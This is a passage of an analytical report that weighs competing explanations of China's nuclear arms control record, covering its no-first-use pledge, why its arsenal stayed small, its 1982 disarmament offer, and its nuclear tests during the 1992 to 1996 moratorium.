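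China's pledge may also have an exception. Gallagher describes an open debate among Chinese experts over whether to threaten nuclear retaliation if an enemy used conventional weapons to cripple China's nuclear forces. She cites research suggesting that the government stays ambiguous about this to deter such an attack.

China's proposed treaty also has gaps. In *China and No First Use*, Alberque objects that it would cover only the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, leaving out other countries with nuclear weapons, and that it ignores the use of nuclear weapons to deter attack in general. The United States would therefore give up more than China, because it would have to weaken its promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and China has made no such promise.

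Defenders of the reciprocity view can point to China's traditional practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. This is a real military disadvantage, because in a surprise attack crews would have to bring the two together while the enemy was trying to destroy both. Outsiders can also observe some of this practice, because depots and transport units are hard to hide completely. Separate storage partly meets the second condition that Talmadge and colleagues identified, since a warhead in a depot can't be used in a sudden first strike, though it could be used in one after a few days' preparation.

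This evidence is getting weaker. Chinese warheads are still not "operational" in the way deployed American and Russian ones are, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) assessed that China deployed some additional warheads during 2025. SIPRI believes China may now occasionally keep a small number on missiles in peacetime, as The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* reports.

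In the 2025 white paper, the government lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is improving. Both are compatible with no first use, because a country may want to launch its missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. But other countries can't easily tell whether missiles kept ready to launch are meant for retaliation or a first strike. Mount recommends that both countries change their plans and deployments to rely less on first use, and he thinks this may matter more than declaring a policy. China could do this by keeping most of its warheads in storage even as it builds more.

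## The view that China puts its own modernization first

A government can sincerely intend to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation and still refuse any limit that would leave it with too few of them. The modernization-first view explains much of China's record this way. Wu Riqiang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sets out this view most fully in *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025). Wu argues that China developed its own approach to arms control because it was the weaker party.

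### Why the weaker side wants something else

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other, expecting an attack, might strike first. Hotlines, launch notifications and regular talks eased that fear. In *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu explains that China has shown little interest in these measures because its leaders wanted above all to have enough weapons left to retaliate after an attack, and a hotline doesn't help with that.

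According to Wu, the main purpose of China's arms control policy has been to protect its military modernization. Beijing therefore puts its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring other countries, and it keeps its forces secret.

In a 2021 Chinese article, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu explained that inspections of the kind the United States and Russia accepted would weaken a deterrent that relies on secrecy. The American and Russian counting rules would not suit China either. They cover only deployed warheads, and China kept most of its warheads in storage, so its total would have been close to zero. A treaty with these rules would have limited almost no Chinese warheads, but Beijing would still have had to show inspectors where its missiles were.

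Wu's account is more credible because it doesn't flatter his government. He describes an arms control policy that shields a weapons program, whereas Beijing's white papers present the policy as a contribution to peace. He also wants the policy to change, and in 2021 he urged China to consider publishing the approximate number of its warheads.

### From nuclear threats to the test ban

Wu traces the policy to the Korean War, when the United States made nuclear threats against China. In January 1955, Chinese leaders decided to build their own bomb. They faced further American threats in two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet threat during the 1969 border conflict. Mao Zedong told colleagues in 1954 that the bomb would "decide our fate" (Zhang 2026, *China’s Nuclear Buildup*).

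China also learned not to rely on a stronger ally. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* records that the Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to give China technical data for making nuclear weapons but, by China's account, canceled the agreement in 1959.

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Wu writes that they tried to bring China into the treaty to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. All three had tested for years and could continue underground, while China had not yet tested. Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud, and Peking Radio called it an attempt "to bind China hand and foot". The State Department denied colluding with Moscow to keep the bomb from China, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. Beijing also proposed a world conference on abolishing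 nuclear weapons, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still cites that proposal as evidence of the country's commitment to disarmament. China exploded its first nuclear device fifteen months after the three powers agreed to the treaty.

Denunciations like these are weak evidence of motive, but an exchange in 1966 is stronger evidence. According to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, the American ambassador asked whether China would consider a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, in connection with the 1963 test ban treaty. China had made that promise on its own in 1964. The New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban* reports that China nevertheless called the proposal "a fraud" to draw it into the treaty, and ruled out joining under any circumstances. If no first use had been China's highest priority, it would have had reason to explore the offer.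 But it was still a year away from its first full-scale thermonuclear test, so a halt to testing would have seriously set back its weapons program. The episode supports Wu's account, although China may also have doubted that the offer was serious.

Beijing saw later American and Soviet proposals as rules that the superpowers wrote for others after finishing their own tests. China still signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996. Wu thinks this locked its program at a low technical level, particularly in warhead reliability and the design of new warheads. Signing is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that China puts modernization first, unless China already had most of what it needed. Zhang reports that the current build-up uses warhead designs that China completed before it stopped testing.

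### Agreements with a stronger party

In the 19th century, foreign powers with stronger militaries forced China to sign treaties that opened its ports and took some of its territory. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks these "unequal treaties" still affect Chinese policy. He says in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. Officials fear a deal that would slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

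This distrust also has practical grounds. A country with better technology can often judge more accurately which limits will hurt the other side, and it may have more ways to get around limits. Wu's history of American and Soviet negotiations gives examples. In the early 1970s, the United States accepted limits on missile defenses that Congress had no plans to fund on a large scale. In return it got a limit on Soviet missiles, which were increasing by about 200 a year. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, also added on-site inspections to proposals that he wanted Moscow to reject. A Chinese official who knew this history could reasonably suspect a similar motive behind an American offer.

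Zhao's point conflicts with Chris McGuire's proposal to widen the American lead in AI until China is willing to sign an agreement. If Zhao is right, a wider gap would also make Beijing more suspicious of the terms and perhaps more determined to catch up before signing.

Inspections may not solve the problem. Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more commonly want trust before they cooperate, according to China-US Focus. Some people in China fear that American requests for AI safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets, The Economist reports. But it also reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. A country determined to catch up first would have little reason to suggest a pause unless it expected others to refuse or wanted to slow the leader. Beijing's September rejection of a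 slowdown fits the modernization-first view better.

### What a rival's pause changes

The modernization-first view holds that Chinese planners already have a goal, and that a rival's restraint is one of several things that might change it. An older academic article, *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, lists four influences on whether China would enlarge its forces: its thinking about nuclear doctrine, its resources, its arms control commitments and American decisions.

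In the earlier hypothetical example, China had 20 missiles and added 5 a year. Suppose its planners want 60 because they expect a rival's defenses to stop half of them. Reaching 60 would take eight more years. If the rival stops building missiles but keeps its defenses, the target is still 60. If the rival gives up its defenses, China needs only 30 missiles and can finish in two years. The kind of restraint therefore matters more than whether the rival shows any.

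The Carnegie Endowment (2020) observed that China had benefited from American and Russian arms control without having to contribute directly. But China did not necessarily exploit their restraint. Zhang thinks Beijing decided the scale of its current build-up during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016, mainly because it feared American missile defenses and weapons that could destroy its forces on the ground.

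In 2021 Wu advised China to make full use of the time before it joined serious negotiations to prepare proposals, fit its modernization to future limits and gain an advantage in the talks. This advice could seem to support the view that China exploits its rivals' restraint, but Wu was describing a period when China was not ready to negotiate, and he did not propose a rapid buildup while a rival paused.

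The modernization-first and reciprocity views both connect China's needs to the threats it faces, but they differ on how China would respond to a fair treaty offered before it had finished modernizing. Suppose all the nuclear powers offered to stop testing a new kind of missile when China was halfway through developing its own. Equal terms would give China a strong reason to sign under the reciprocity view, but under the modernization-first view it would delay until its missile was finished, even if it considered the terms fair.

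### Pressure and confidence

Wu predicts that pressure will harden China's refusal, citing the first Trump administration's failed attempt in 2020 to shame Beijing into negotiations. That January, a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of using China to "dodge and shift" its responsibilities for disarmament, according to The Japan Times (2020). Jiang (2026) also warns in *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* that new American deployments may provoke tougher Chinese measures.

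The 2020 case is weak evidence, because China might have refused anyway. Wu's own history also includes a case where pressure came before an agreement. In 1979 NATO offered to negotiate over Soviet medium-range missiles while preparing to deploy its own. Moscow walked out of the talks when deployment began in 1983, but agreed four years later that both sides would destroy all such missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then, so pressure alone can't explain the agreement.

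Zhao argues in *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Beijing responds more to collective international pressure than to American demands, because it wants a reputation as a responsible nuclear power.

Wu also predicts that China will find arms control easier to accept once it is confident that its forces could survive a first strike. He expects this confidence to help with launch notifications and other risk-reduction measures, but he considers numerical limits unrealistic while China remains far behind. Rust (2025), in *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, also thinks China's growing arsenal may create an opening for risk reduction.

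Zhao gives a reason to doubt this. He writes that Beijing thinks its stronger arsenal has already made Washington more careful about Taiwan and other Chinese interests. In that case, greater confidence could encourage China to keep building. The Soviet Union was also slow to become more open as it grew more confident. When it signed the first strategic arms agreement in 1972, Moscow had more offensive missiles than the United States but refused to provide any data about them. It accepted detailed on-site inspections only in the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles.

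China's confidence in its forces also can't explain every decision it makes about talks. According to the Arms Control Association, China discussed nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023 but did not continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. China's arsenal was growing at the time. Jiang explains that, unlike Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, Beijing does not separate nuclear talks from trade, Taiwan and the rest of its relationship with the United States.

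The Shenzhen summit gives Wu's prediction some support, because it led to plans for risk-reduction talks, the kind of arms control he expected to come first. In his published remarks, Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. Trump said the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If the offer was serious, it is harder for Wu to explain, because China would be considering a cap while still far behind and while Washington planned Golden Dome, a large missile defense system.

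### Conduct that would count against the view

The modernization-first view is as hard to disprove as the exploitation view, because supporters can explain any decision afterwards by saying that China had, or had not, finished modernizing. To test the view, they have to estimate what China still needs, and do so before they know its decision.

Zhang's account of the 1980s shows why that estimate is difficult. He writes that Chinese leaders judged their force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped building. China still had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States. This would contradict a theory that China always builds until it can deter every stronger power. Zhang explains that Washington was then a quasi-ally, so China did not need to deter it. That is plausible, but a supporter who could redefine China's main adversary after every decision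 could never be proved wrong.

The clearest evidence against this view would be if China froze, under inspection, a weapon it was still developing and needed for retaliation, while the threat to its forces remained the same. That would favor the reciprocity view. If a rival's pause caused China to suddenly speed up its weapons programs when it faced no new threat, that would also count against this view and would favor the exploitation view.

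### Four points of disagreement

The three views differ on four questions that the record can help to answer.

| | Exploitation view | Reciprocity view | Modernization-first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was China's past restraint chosen? | Rarely, if it cost anything | Yes, because of its doctrine | Partly, but weakness limited what it could build |
| Does China use the time rivals give it? | Yes, it speeds up | No, it answers restraint or keeps to its policy | It continues its own program and may gain ground |
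| Does China keep what it signs? | Only where cheating is risky or compliance is cheap | Generally, if the terms are fair | Usually, because it signs after meeting its main needs |
| Does China answer unilateral pledges? | No, it takes advantage of them | Yes, if they move toward its idea of fairness | Only if they reduce a threat to its forces |

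## Was the small arsenal of 1964 to 2019 chosen or forced?

Ten years after its first nuclear test, China had about 75 nuclear warheads and some tens of gravity bombs (bombs dropped from aircraft). It may have had as many as 151 warheads by 1985, roughly half as many as Britain and France, and it had about 120 in 2008. These estimates appear in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010), the most detailed study of why the force stayed small. The American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times larger than China's in the mid-1980s.

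Washington and Moscow then made deep cuts. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018). By 2018 the United States and Russia had cut their forces by 90 percent, according to *Dragon in the Room* (Haynes, 2018), which put China's force at about 260 strategic weapons.

Estimates of China's arsenal are rough. Sands (1995), in *Evolution of China's Nuclear Capability*, gave a total of about 300 deployed weapons, taken from the same reference book that Fravel and Medeiros used for their figure of 151 warheads. The two figures may cover different weapons, since Fravel and Medeiros write that China may also have built as many as 130 gravity bombs, which would bring their total to 281. Small rises and falls in these estimates therefore mean little. But from the mid-1980s to 2018 they all lie between about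 120 and 300, and the rapid growth came afterwards.

The force was also weak for its size. Most of the missiles sat in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them up and fill them with liquid fuel before launch. China had no early warning of a missile attack. An enemy that struck first might have destroyed nearly the whole force.

Gallagher notes that Americans often assume China was too poor and backward to build a larger arsenal. Fravel and Medeiros give more weight to what its leaders believed. China showed restraint if it could have built many more warheads and decided not to. Otherwise, the small arsenal is no evidence of how it behaves when it has a choice.

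### What Mao and Deng thought the bomb was for

China's leaders wanted nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack and to stop other countries from coercing China with nuclear threats. China did face such threats. NTI's *China Nuclear Overview* records that in January 1955 the American admiral Arthur Radford publicly advocated using nuclear weapons if China invaded South Korea. Mao Zedong said the following year that China could not do without the bomb if it didn't want to be bullied.

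Mao thought neither purpose required many weapons. He said in 1960 that China might produce a few atomic bombs but had no intention of using them. A few months after the first test, he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that "to have a few is just fine". According to Richard Nixon's second-hand account in his memoirs, Mao also told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six bombs, nobody could bomb his cities.

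The no-first-use pledge of October 1964 followed from this view. If the bomb was only for preventing nuclear attack and nuclear threats, China gave up nothing it wanted by promising not to use it first. Premier Zhou Enlai had argued in 1955 that countries might be deterred from using atomic weapons, as they had been from using chemical weapons, because their enemies had them too. In its statement on the day of the test, Beijing also renewed its call for a world conference on abolishing nuclear weapons. As a first step, it wanted countries that had the bomb, or soon would, to promise not to use it.

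On its own, the pledge is weak evidence of restraint. A country with one tested device could not have gained by attacking a superpower, and the promise helped Beijing present itself to non-nuclear countries as different from Washington and Moscow. China's conduct over the next three decades is better evidence. Fravel and Medeiros found no serious effort to develop battlefield nuclear weapons. Some evidence suggests China designed low-yield weapons, but it didn't put them into service. Its first comprehensive book on military strategy, published in 1987, described only one kind of nuclear operation, a counterstrike after an enemy's nuclear attack.

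A country that plans only to retaliate also needs fewer weapons than one that plans to strike first. Suppose a country wants to destroy 1,000 enemy missile silos in a first strike and assigns two warheads to each, so it needs 2,000 warheads. A country that only wants ten warheads to reach enemy cities, and expects to lose nine-tenths of its force before it can respond, needs 100.

Deng Xiaoping kept Mao's policy. In 1978 he set the guideline that strategic weapons should be "few but capable", and told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing them once it could counterattack. In 1983 he told Canada's prime minister that an attacker would "suffer some retaliation", which he evidently considered enough. Neither he nor Mao ever said how many warheads had to survive an attack. Fravel and Medeiros call the policy *assured retaliation* rather than minimum deterrence because the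 leaders cared about being able to strike back and never worked out the smallest force that would do it.

China's habit of storing warheads apart from missiles fits the same policy. In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, Pan Zhenqiang explains that a country that will only retaliate has no need to keep its weapons on high alert. In the early decades, though, separate storage was a small sacrifice, because crews already needed a long time to prepare a liquid-fueled missile and attaching the warhead was only part of the delay. It became a larger sacrifice when China acquired missiles that could otherwise launch quickly.

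Scholars have drawn on different evidence for these beliefs. Jeffrey Lewis argued in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007) that China's leaders thought a country could achieve deterrence early and with few weapons. Fravel and Medeiros object that he inferred this belief largely from the small size of the force. If they are right, his argument cannot settle whether the leaders chose that size, because it assumes that they did. Fravel and Medeiros rely instead on speeches, memoirs and party records, in which the same ideas recur over decades. But leaders who cannot afford a large force have good reason to praise a small one, so speeches from the years when China could have built more are stronger evidence.

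### When each constraint applied

The usual explanations for a forced choice apply to different years, and some of them limited only part of the force.

| Constraint | When it could have kept the arsenal small | When it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 1960s and 1970s | From the early 1980s |
| Loss of Soviet help | Early and mid-1960s; until the mid-1980s for submarines | From the late 1960s for warheads |
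| Cultural Revolution | 1966 to 1976; until the mid-1980s for military planning | From the mid-1980s |
| Immature missiles and submarines | Until the 2000s for survivable weapons that could reach the United States | From the 1970s for shorter-range missiles |
| Limited plutonium | The first years of the program | By the 1990s, for a force of up to about 300 warheads |

Poverty certainly mattered at first, but Fravel and Medeiros write that money for modernization became available after the early 1980s. Military spending rose fourfold between 1994 and 2004, yet the number of warheads was still in the low hundreds. *China's Views on Arms Control and Proliferation Issues*, a declassified U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency paper from the late 1980s, reported that China had diverted more than 70 percent of its nuclear ministry's resources to civilian goods and nuclear energy. The agency believed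 that developing and deploying new nuclear weapons was not a priority for China at the time. China was still poor, so this was partly a decision about what it could afford. But a government that felt it urgently needed more warheads would probably not have turned its weapons factories over to civilian production.

The break with Moscow slowed China's nuclear program but gave China more reason to want one. According to Sands, the Soviet Union had basically designed and built China's early nuclear industry before it ended all nuclear cooperation in 1960. China still tested a bomb four years later and a full-scale thermonuclear one in 1967. The setback lasted much longer for submarines. China began copying a Soviet submarine missile in June 1960 but took another 25 years to deploy a missile submarine, largely because its engineers struggled to build a safe and reliable reactor. The Soviet Union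 had meanwhile become an enemy, but China did not build a robust deterrent against it, even after the Soviet threats of 1969.

The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and society, explains China's lack of nuclear plans better than its small number of warheads. By 1969 the army's main research academy had lost 70 percent of its authorized staff. The missile force did not set up a headquarters research office until 1978, and China's first systematic study of how to use nuclear weapons probably appeared in the mid-1980s. Yet China tested a thermonuclear weapon during the upheaval, and must have built most of its first 75 warheads in the same years. The shortage of planners may still have indirectly limited the number of warheads, because officers without a war plan had no list of targets to show that they needed more.

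### The missiles that arrived late

The case that China was forced to keep a small arsenal is most convincing for long-range missiles. John Lewis and Xue Litai, whose *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) is a standard history of the program, argue that in the 1960s and 1970s China's modernization followed whatever technology became available. Their account shows that China planned long-range missiles well before it could build them. In 1963 a special commission ordered a family of missiles, and its planners matched each of four ranges to a theoretical American target: Japan, the Philippines, Guam and the continental United States. The DF-5, the missile meant to reach the continental United States, did not enter service until the early 1980s. China reportedly had only four of them by the early 1990s and about twenty by the mid-to-late 1990s.

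No other part of the force could make up for this. Chinese bombers could reach only the Russian Far East or Japan. China's one missile submarine never patrolled with its missiles before it entered a refit in the mid-1990s. Britain and France had put missile submarines to sea about fifteen years before China did. Missiles on road vehicles are much harder to find and destroy than missiles in silos, but China had only recently deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missiles when Fravel and Medeiros published in 2010.

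Delays in missile development do not fully explain the small arsenal, because China already had missiles that could hit Soviet targets in the Far East and could have built more of them. But planners had a reason to wait for missiles that were more likely to survive a first strike. Suppose a first strike would destroy 90 percent of missiles in silos and 50 percent of missiles on trucks. Twenty silo missiles would leave two for retaliation and forty would leave four, while twenty truck-mounted missiles would leave ten. A government with limited money that wanted to be able to retaliate could sensibly develop truck-mounted missiles instead of building more silo missiles.

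General Zhang Aiping, who became defense minister in 1982, described the program the same way. In a 1981 speech, he said China's task was to make its weapons reliable, help them survive a surprise attack and shorten the time they took to launch, and he explicitly rejected comparing numbers with the enemy. The speech is consistent with believing that a few weapons were enough, but also with waiting for missiles worth mass-producing.

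Plutonium was much less of an obstacle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonproliferation group, estimates China's military stock at 2.9 tons, give or take 0.6 tons. At 4 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 725 warheads, or 575 if the stock is only 2.3 tons. Production reportedly stopped in 1991, so China probably had most of this stock by then. It could have roughly doubled its arsenal without restarting production.

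The halt in production was therefore a smaller sacrifice than it appears, because China already had more of the material than it was using. China also did not declare the halt, which kept open the option to restart.

Before about 1980, China's leaders believed in a small nuclear force and also had limited means to build a larger one, and no record of that period can fully separate the two reasons. From the mid-1980s, China could probably have built considerably more warheads, but its leaders decided not to. They had much less choice about how many of their warheads could survive an attack and reach the United States.

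### The offer of 1982

China could choose to keep its arsenal small without intending to answer a rival's restraint. Its clearest statement of what it would do if its rivals held back is an offer, cited by Gallagher, that it made in June 1982 at a special session of the United Nations General Assembly on disarmament. If the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, China would stop too. In Pan's summary, it would also negotiate with the other nuclear powers on reducing their arsenals in reasonable proportions. The plan became known as "three stops and one reduction".

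Pan points out that people often overlook the plan's first article. Under it, all nuclear states would agree not to use nuclear weapons. Until they reached that agreement, they would promise not to use them first against each other, or at all against non-nuclear countries.

The CIA's *China at the UN*, written before the session, described the Chinese as highly skeptical of disarmament negotiations. It predicted that they would use the meeting to set themselves apart from the superpowers and win favor with developing countries. The offer carried little risk in 1982, because neither superpower was close to halving its arsenal. But an insincere offer can still be informative if the other side later meets its terms.

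By the late 1980s, while the superpowers were still negotiating cuts in strategic weapons, China's terms already looked stiffer. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Beijing now called a 50 percent cut in those weapons a step forward and said that world safety would require a drastic reduction. The agency judged that Beijing had "no intention" of negotiating over its own forces. Beijing had welcomed the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which also covered Soviet missiles in Asia that had worried China. It also welcomed the trend toward further cuts, but offered no limit of its own in return.

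### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would make large cuts in its nuclear forces without waiting for a treaty, and challenged Moscow to take comparable steps. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. Bush announced further measures on January 28, 1992, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin replied the next day. Koch calls these measures "unilateral-reciprocal". In this report's terms, Bush began with unilateral restraint, and Moscow reciprocated.

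China did not join in. In October 1991 the official Chinese magazine *Outlook* ran an article on why Gorbachev had answered so quickly. A U.S. government translation appeared in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1991). The article said that short-range nuclear weapons were left over from the Cold War, Moscow feared losing control of them as the Soviet Union broke up, Moscow needed to save money, and Gorbachev needed to recover his prestige. It added that both countries still had more than enough strategic weapons and could cut much further, but it proposed no steps for China to take.

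The magazine's account of Soviet motives was reasonable. It also shows why a country may do little in return for a rival's restraint. If Chinese officials believed that Moscow was giving up weapons it no longer wanted, they had no reason to think they owed it anything.

According to Sands, who relies on a 1992 journal article, China responded to the American and Russian cuts by declaring that it would join nuclear disarmament only when the two countries "cut their nuclear arsenal to China's level". In 1982 it had asked for cuts of 50 percent. The *Outlook* article estimated that the Soviet Union had between 15,000 and 20,000 short-range warheads alone. Even at the lower figure, Moscow would have had to eliminate 98 percent of them, along with all its long-range weapons, to reach China's level of about 300.

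The 1992 wording is second-hand, but later Chinese statements are consistent with it. Wang Jia, another contributor to the Carnegie collection, traces China's disarmament positions from the 1960s onward. At the United Nations in 1994, China asked the major nuclear powers for significant reductions without specifying a percentage. In 2005 it described a process in which the superpowers would first reduce their arsenals to the level of the other nuclear states. It also wanted them to destroy the weapons they removed from service, because a stored warhead can be put back on a missile.

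Beijing can fairly say in its defense that the superpowers met only some of its 1982 terms. The United States halved its stockpile, but outsiders could not fully verify what Moscow had done, because the 1991 pledges included no inspections. Both countries kept improving their weapons. Pan argues that the cuts were a step in modernizing the two arsenals and did not reduce either country's ability to fight a nuclear war. The United States also refused to promise no first use, which was part of the first article in China's plan. When President Clinton visited Beijing in 1998, China pressed him for a mutual pledge but got only an agreement that the two countries would not aim their missiles at each other.

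The defense is weaker because China didn't stick to those terms. It replaced the 50 percent figure with a much more demanding one, or with none, when it could have said after 1991 that the cut was nearly complete and that only the ban on improvements and the no-first-use pledge remained. The change is harder to excuse because Gallagher reports that China considered its terms essentially met by 1996.

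China also had fewer of the kinds of weapons that Washington and Moscow were withdrawing. It had no nuclear weapons abroad and no large stock of battlefield weapons. But it could have responded in other ways, such as publishing the size of its arsenal or promising not to enlarge it. It could also have announced that it was ending plutonium production for weapons, which would have required very little of China and shown Washington a response. It is unknown whether Beijing stopped production because of the superpowers' cuts or because it had enough plutonium.

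In an official arms control paper that the Nautilus Institute (2015) republished, the Chinese government listed the disarmament measures it had taken unilaterally. The list included a smaller army, lower military spending, tighter export controls and the conversion of defense factories to civilian work, but no cut in nuclear weapons.

Other small nuclear powers did make such cuts. Over roughly two decades, Britain halved its nuclear force and France cut its own by a third, according to Haynes, without waiting for the United States and Russia to come down to their level. Their decision was easier because the Soviet threat that had justified their weapons was gone and they were American allies. China was on worse terms with Washington than in the 1980s, and there was little support at home for going further. Pan recalls that when a few Chinese scholars proposed unilateral nuclear disarmament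 in the 1990s, members of the public called them traitors.

### Why neither growth nor cuts abroad moved the total

Deng said in 1981 that China would "have more if they have more". If he meant warheads, China didn't follow his rule. In the mid-1980s it had a tiny fraction of either superpower's warheads and was moving its nuclear industry to civilian work. When the American stockpile fell by half in the early 1990s, China did not cut its own or rush to catch up. For about three decades, the size of its rivals' arsenals seems to have had little effect on how many warheads it built.

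China's small arsenal after 1991 is a problem for the view that it exploits rivals' restraint, because those years were an excellent opportunity to build more weapons. Its rivals were dismantling thousands of weapons, its economy was booming and it had enough plutonium for hundreds more warheads. Supporters of the exploitation view can point out that the number of DF-5s rose from four to about twenty during those years. That was a real gain in China's ability to strike the United States, but the increase was small and the missile had been in development since the 1960s. Supporters can also argue that China was waiting until it had missiles good enough to be worth building in large numbers. That would explain the delay, but it would mean that the timing depended on China's own engineering.

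The reciprocity view fits the record only somewhat better. The stable total is consistent with Beijing's claim that it never joined the arms race. It doesn't support the idea that China answers restraint with restraint, because China didn't cut its arsenal, cap it or keep to the terms it had offered in 1982. Haynes reports that Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, suggested in 2011 that further American and Russian cuts might give China the confidence to set a ceiling on its strategic forces. The two countries made further cuts under New START, but China didn't announce a ceiling.

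The modernization-first view fits China's slow, steady work on survivable missiles and its refusal to negotiate in the meantime. But it has difficulty explaining why China moved resources away from its nuclear program in the 1980s, when its force was still highly vulnerable. Supporters would have to say that China put economic modernization ahead of military modernization. That was Deng's policy, but it makes the view less specific about weapons.

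China responded to some changes abroad, though not to the size of other arsenals. Fravel and Medeiros write that China sped up its nuclear modernization after the Cold War as relations with the United States worsened and a conflict over Taiwan became more likely. They add that Chinese planners knew the number of weapons would matter if their opponents built missile defenses. The 1987 strategy book had already recommended "appropriately increasing" the number of missiles. So the leaders' preference for a few weapons always depended on how many they expected to survive an attack and get through missile defenses.

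Outside experts underestimated how much that condition mattered. In 2015 the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* reported that Chinese analysts worried that American advances might undermine China's ability to retaliate. It nevertheless predicted that China would expand its arsenal only modestly. The arsenal has more than doubled since then. China's restraint may have lasted only as long as its leaders thought a small force was enough, though fifty years of small numbers had made it look like a fixed habit.

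## Nuclear testing during the moratorium of 1992 to 1996

For nearly four years in the 1990s, China tested nuclear weapons while the United States and Russia did not. This is the closest parallel in China's record to one side pausing in a technology race. The United States stopped without a promise from Beijing, while China was well behind and developing new warheads. China carried out seven more tests, then stopped in July 1996 and signed the test ban treaty two months later.

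China had faced a similar choice over atmospheric testing. It denounced the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests, and never joined it. But it held its last atmospheric test in October 1980, and in 1986 it announced that it would hold no more. By then it could test underground, so it gave up much less by following the rule than it would have in 1963.

### How the other powers came to stop

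*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the testing halts of 1991 and 1992 largely to domestic pressure. Rebecca Johnson campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace before reporting on the negotiations from Geneva, so she may give campaigners more credit than others would.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on October 5, 1991, under pressure from a popular movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had a test site. A leaked memo showed that Boris Yeltsin was willing to resume them in 1992, but he backed down after campaigners publicized the memo. President François Mitterrand suspended French tests on April 8, 1992, shortly after the Greens won almost 15 percent of the vote in regional elections. Johnson suspects that Mitterrand expected the other powers to keep testing, which would let France take credit for stopping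 and resume when it was ready.

President George H. W. Bush opposed a halt, and the United States tested again three weeks after the French announcement. Congress then attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that included money for several states important to Bush's re-election campaign, and he signed it. The law set September 30, 1996 as the target date for a treaty. Britain used the American test site in Nevada, so it had to stop too, although one device was already in its shaft.

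In July 1993 President Clinton extended the moratorium by 15 months, on condition that no other nuclear power tested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Upgrading Nuclear Arms, Experts Say*. Most officials at the American weapons laboratories wanted more tests, but Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, concluded after hearing both sides that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without them. If she was right, the halt hindered the United States less than it would have hindered a country still designing new warheads.

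Chinese planners had good reason to doubt that these halts would last, but they could also see a permanent ban coming, and neither prospect encouraged them to delay testing. If China joined the halts and they then collapsed, it would have stopped for nothing, and if the halts led to a treaty, it had only about three years left to test.

### China's tests from 1992 to 1996

The yields in the table come from the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, except where another source is named.

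| Date | Estimated yield in kilotons | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 1992 | 660 to 1,000 | France had stopped testing six weeks earlier |
| September 25, 1992 | 1 to 20 | The US Congress had just voted for a moratorium |
| October 5, 1993 | 40 to 80 (Los Angeles Times: 90) | Clinton had publicly asked China not to test |
| June 10, 1994 | 10 to 100 | Test ban negotiations were in their first year |
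| October 7, 1994 | 40 to 150 | The first year of negotiations had ended without a treaty |
| May 15, 1995 | 40 to 150 (Johnson: 85 to 110) | Four days earlier, the nuclear powers had promised "utmost restraint" |
| August 17, 1995 | 20 to 80 | Six days earlier, Clinton had backed a ban on tests of any size |
| June 8, 1996 | 20 to 80 | Two days earlier, China had made a major concession in Geneva |
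| July 29, 1996 | 1 to 5 | China began its own moratorium the next day |

Outsiders estimate yields mainly from seismic waves, whose strength also depends on the rock around the shaft, so the estimates have wide ranges and differ between sources. Many news reports put the May 1992 test at one megaton, while a respected group of analysts put it closer to 660 kilotons. Even the lower figure is more than four times the limit that the United States and the Soviet Union had set for their own underground tests.

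China tested nuclear weapons about once a year in the decade before 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times. From 1992 to 1996 it tested nearly twice a year. The exploitation view predicts such an increase, but the timing does not quite fit because both 1992 tests took place before the American moratorium became law.

### What the tests were for

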